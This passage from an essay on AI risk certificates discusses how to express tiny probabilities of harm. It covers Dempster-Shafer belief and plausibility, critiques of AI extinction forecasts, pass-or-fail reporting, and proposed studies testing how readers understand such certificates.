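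Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, but that assumes the hidden sides are like the ones you have seen.

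A single probability can hide large differences in how much an expert knows, and an official would surely want to know about them. One expert may have evidence with a weight of 0.25 for a catastrophe and 0.75 against it. Another may have evidence with a weight of only 0.001 for and 0.003 against, with ignorance making up the remaining 0.996. Both say 25 per cent because the ratio is the same, but the Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second.

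For the example certificate, suppose the reviewers treat the 6 per cent chance that the models are wrong as pure ignorance. Belief in harm is then about one in a billion per system per year, and Plausibility is about 6 per cent. This Plausibility equals the overall bound with v set to 1, so with Lohn's method the reviewers don't have to guess v. But readers learn almost nothing about the system from the 6 per cent figure, except that its reviewers are 94 per cent sure of the models.

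Lohn acknowledges that the method's results can depend heavily on the rule used to combine experts' answers. Suppose one expert assigns a probability of 15 per cent to a catastrophe, another assigns 20 per cent, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe. Dempster's rule gives a Plausibility of 4 per cent and Yager's rule gives 32 per cent. In a paradox devised by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99 per cent sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99 per cent sure of concussion, while each allows a 1 per cent chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

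Lohn counts the familiar names as an advantage, but they might equally mislead readers, since "belief" usually means an opinion and "plausible" usually means fairly likely. A certificate that gives a range, weights and an allowance for wrong models already contains most of the same information. A regulator could still usefully examine e and v by asking experts Lohn's two extra questions, how certain they are that a harm will occur and how certain they are that it won't.

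### Are such numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore forecasts of human extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, by deducing it from a trusted theory or by pointing to a record of good judgement. For extinction by AI, there are no similar past events and there is no trusted theory. A good record in other subjects doesn't help either, because scoring methods barely penalise forecasters for overestimating rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. Showing that the other is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

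Their objection applies less to u than to a forecast of extinction, because u follows from a written model of a defined harm and another team can repeat the calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroid impacts, where physics and thousands of small impacts support the estimate. A similar exception might apply to a certificate for an aircraft controller, but probably not to one for a system that negotiates with people, because its model would rely heavily on the social guesswork they criticise.

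It applies fully to e and v. They write that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. The guesses for e and v account for more than 99 per cent of the overall bound in the rewritten certificate.

But the decision still depends on guesses when the certificate omits them. An official who approves the system on the strength of u alone is acting as if ev were negligible, which is also a guess, and an optimistic one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more generally that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable when a choice can't be put off, since doing nothing is also a choice. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if uncertainty prevents anyone from saying that the risk is high, it also prevents them from saying that it is low.

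Narayanan and Kapoor's appeal to legitimacy is a better argument. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to explain where the probability came from. They use this against limits on AI development, but it seems to apply equally to a company that wants permission to expose the public to a risk. They ask forecasters to publish their methods and evidence, and they don't object to forecasts in principle. A certificate can partly satisfy them by marking u as calculated and e and v as judged, and by giving the judges' names and reasons.

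### Words, or a simple pass

Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that experts put numbers on vague fears, and that policymakers then turn these numbers back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15 per cent. That is about a thousand times the probability that Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic.

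One remedy is to print words and numbers together, which experiments on the IPCC's phrases support, but the words would add little for probabilities this small. Words are more useful for the evidence rating, because no number is available and most people can understand "low confidence in the models".

A simpler remedy is to tell the public only whether the system passed or failed. Passengers board aircraft without seeing the figure of one in a billion per flight hour, and Levy and Perl's proposed certificate also ends in a pass or a fail. A pass is hard to misremember, and nobody has to judge a tiny number. This works for aircraft largely because the public can see how rarely they crash. AI has no such record, so people would have to trust a regulator they can't yet check. Reporting only the result also hides how close the decision was. The example system passes if the limit applies to the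 models' bound and fails if it applies to the overall bound, so "passed" would conceal the main disagreement. A reasonable compromise is for the public statement to give the decision first and then the numbers.

### Testing the certificate on readers

No published study appears to have tested how readers understand a certificate that gives a tiny probability of harm from AI. Wilson and colleagues say that their report card still needs testing. In the nearest study, *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a one-page summary of an AI system's risks and benefits and tested it on 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public. Each participant wrote an email for or against one AI system after reading the card, and another about a different system after reading a full report. People worked faster and wrote better emails with the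 card. However, the card gave a risk class from the EU's AI Act rather than a probability, and people can write a good email without understanding how large a risk is.

The European Union sets a stricter precedent in medicine by requiring drug companies to test their leaflets on patients. Under its guidance, 90 per cent of participants should find each piece of information, and 90 per cent of those should show that they understand it. A regulator could set a similar pass mark for harm certificates before anyone sees the test results.

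For the public, researchers could randomly assign people to read "at most one in a million per year", the original certificate or the new statement. Some of those with the new statement would see the figure of 1,000 accidents a year, and others would read only that the systems might be much more dangerous. Within each group, the bound should vary from one in a billion to one in a thousand, to find out whether readers notice. The questions should cover the likely misreadings:

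- Is the stated bound the company's best guess?
- How many accidents should we expect if 100,000 systems run for ten years?
- What happens to the figure if the models are wrong?
- Is the risk zero?

Participants should be able to give answers as small as one in a billion, and they should answer again a week later without seeing the text again. The researchers should also measure trust in the figure and in the regulator. To reliably detect a rise in correct answers from 50 to 65 per cent, they would need about 170 people in each group.

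Officials are harder to recruit, so each could judge several invented applications in random order, some with the original certificate and some with the technical entry. The applications should include a system that meets the legal limit only if its models are right. Officials could reasonably approve or refuse it, but the researchers could check whether they mention the models in explaining their decisions. The researchers could also show officials two certificates with the same overall bound, one with a much lower u, and see whether they prefer the one with the lower u.

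Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend that a document's designers stay out of its testing sessions. If readers of the new statement do no better than readers of "at most one in a million", the regulator should rewrite it and test it again on people who have seen neither version.
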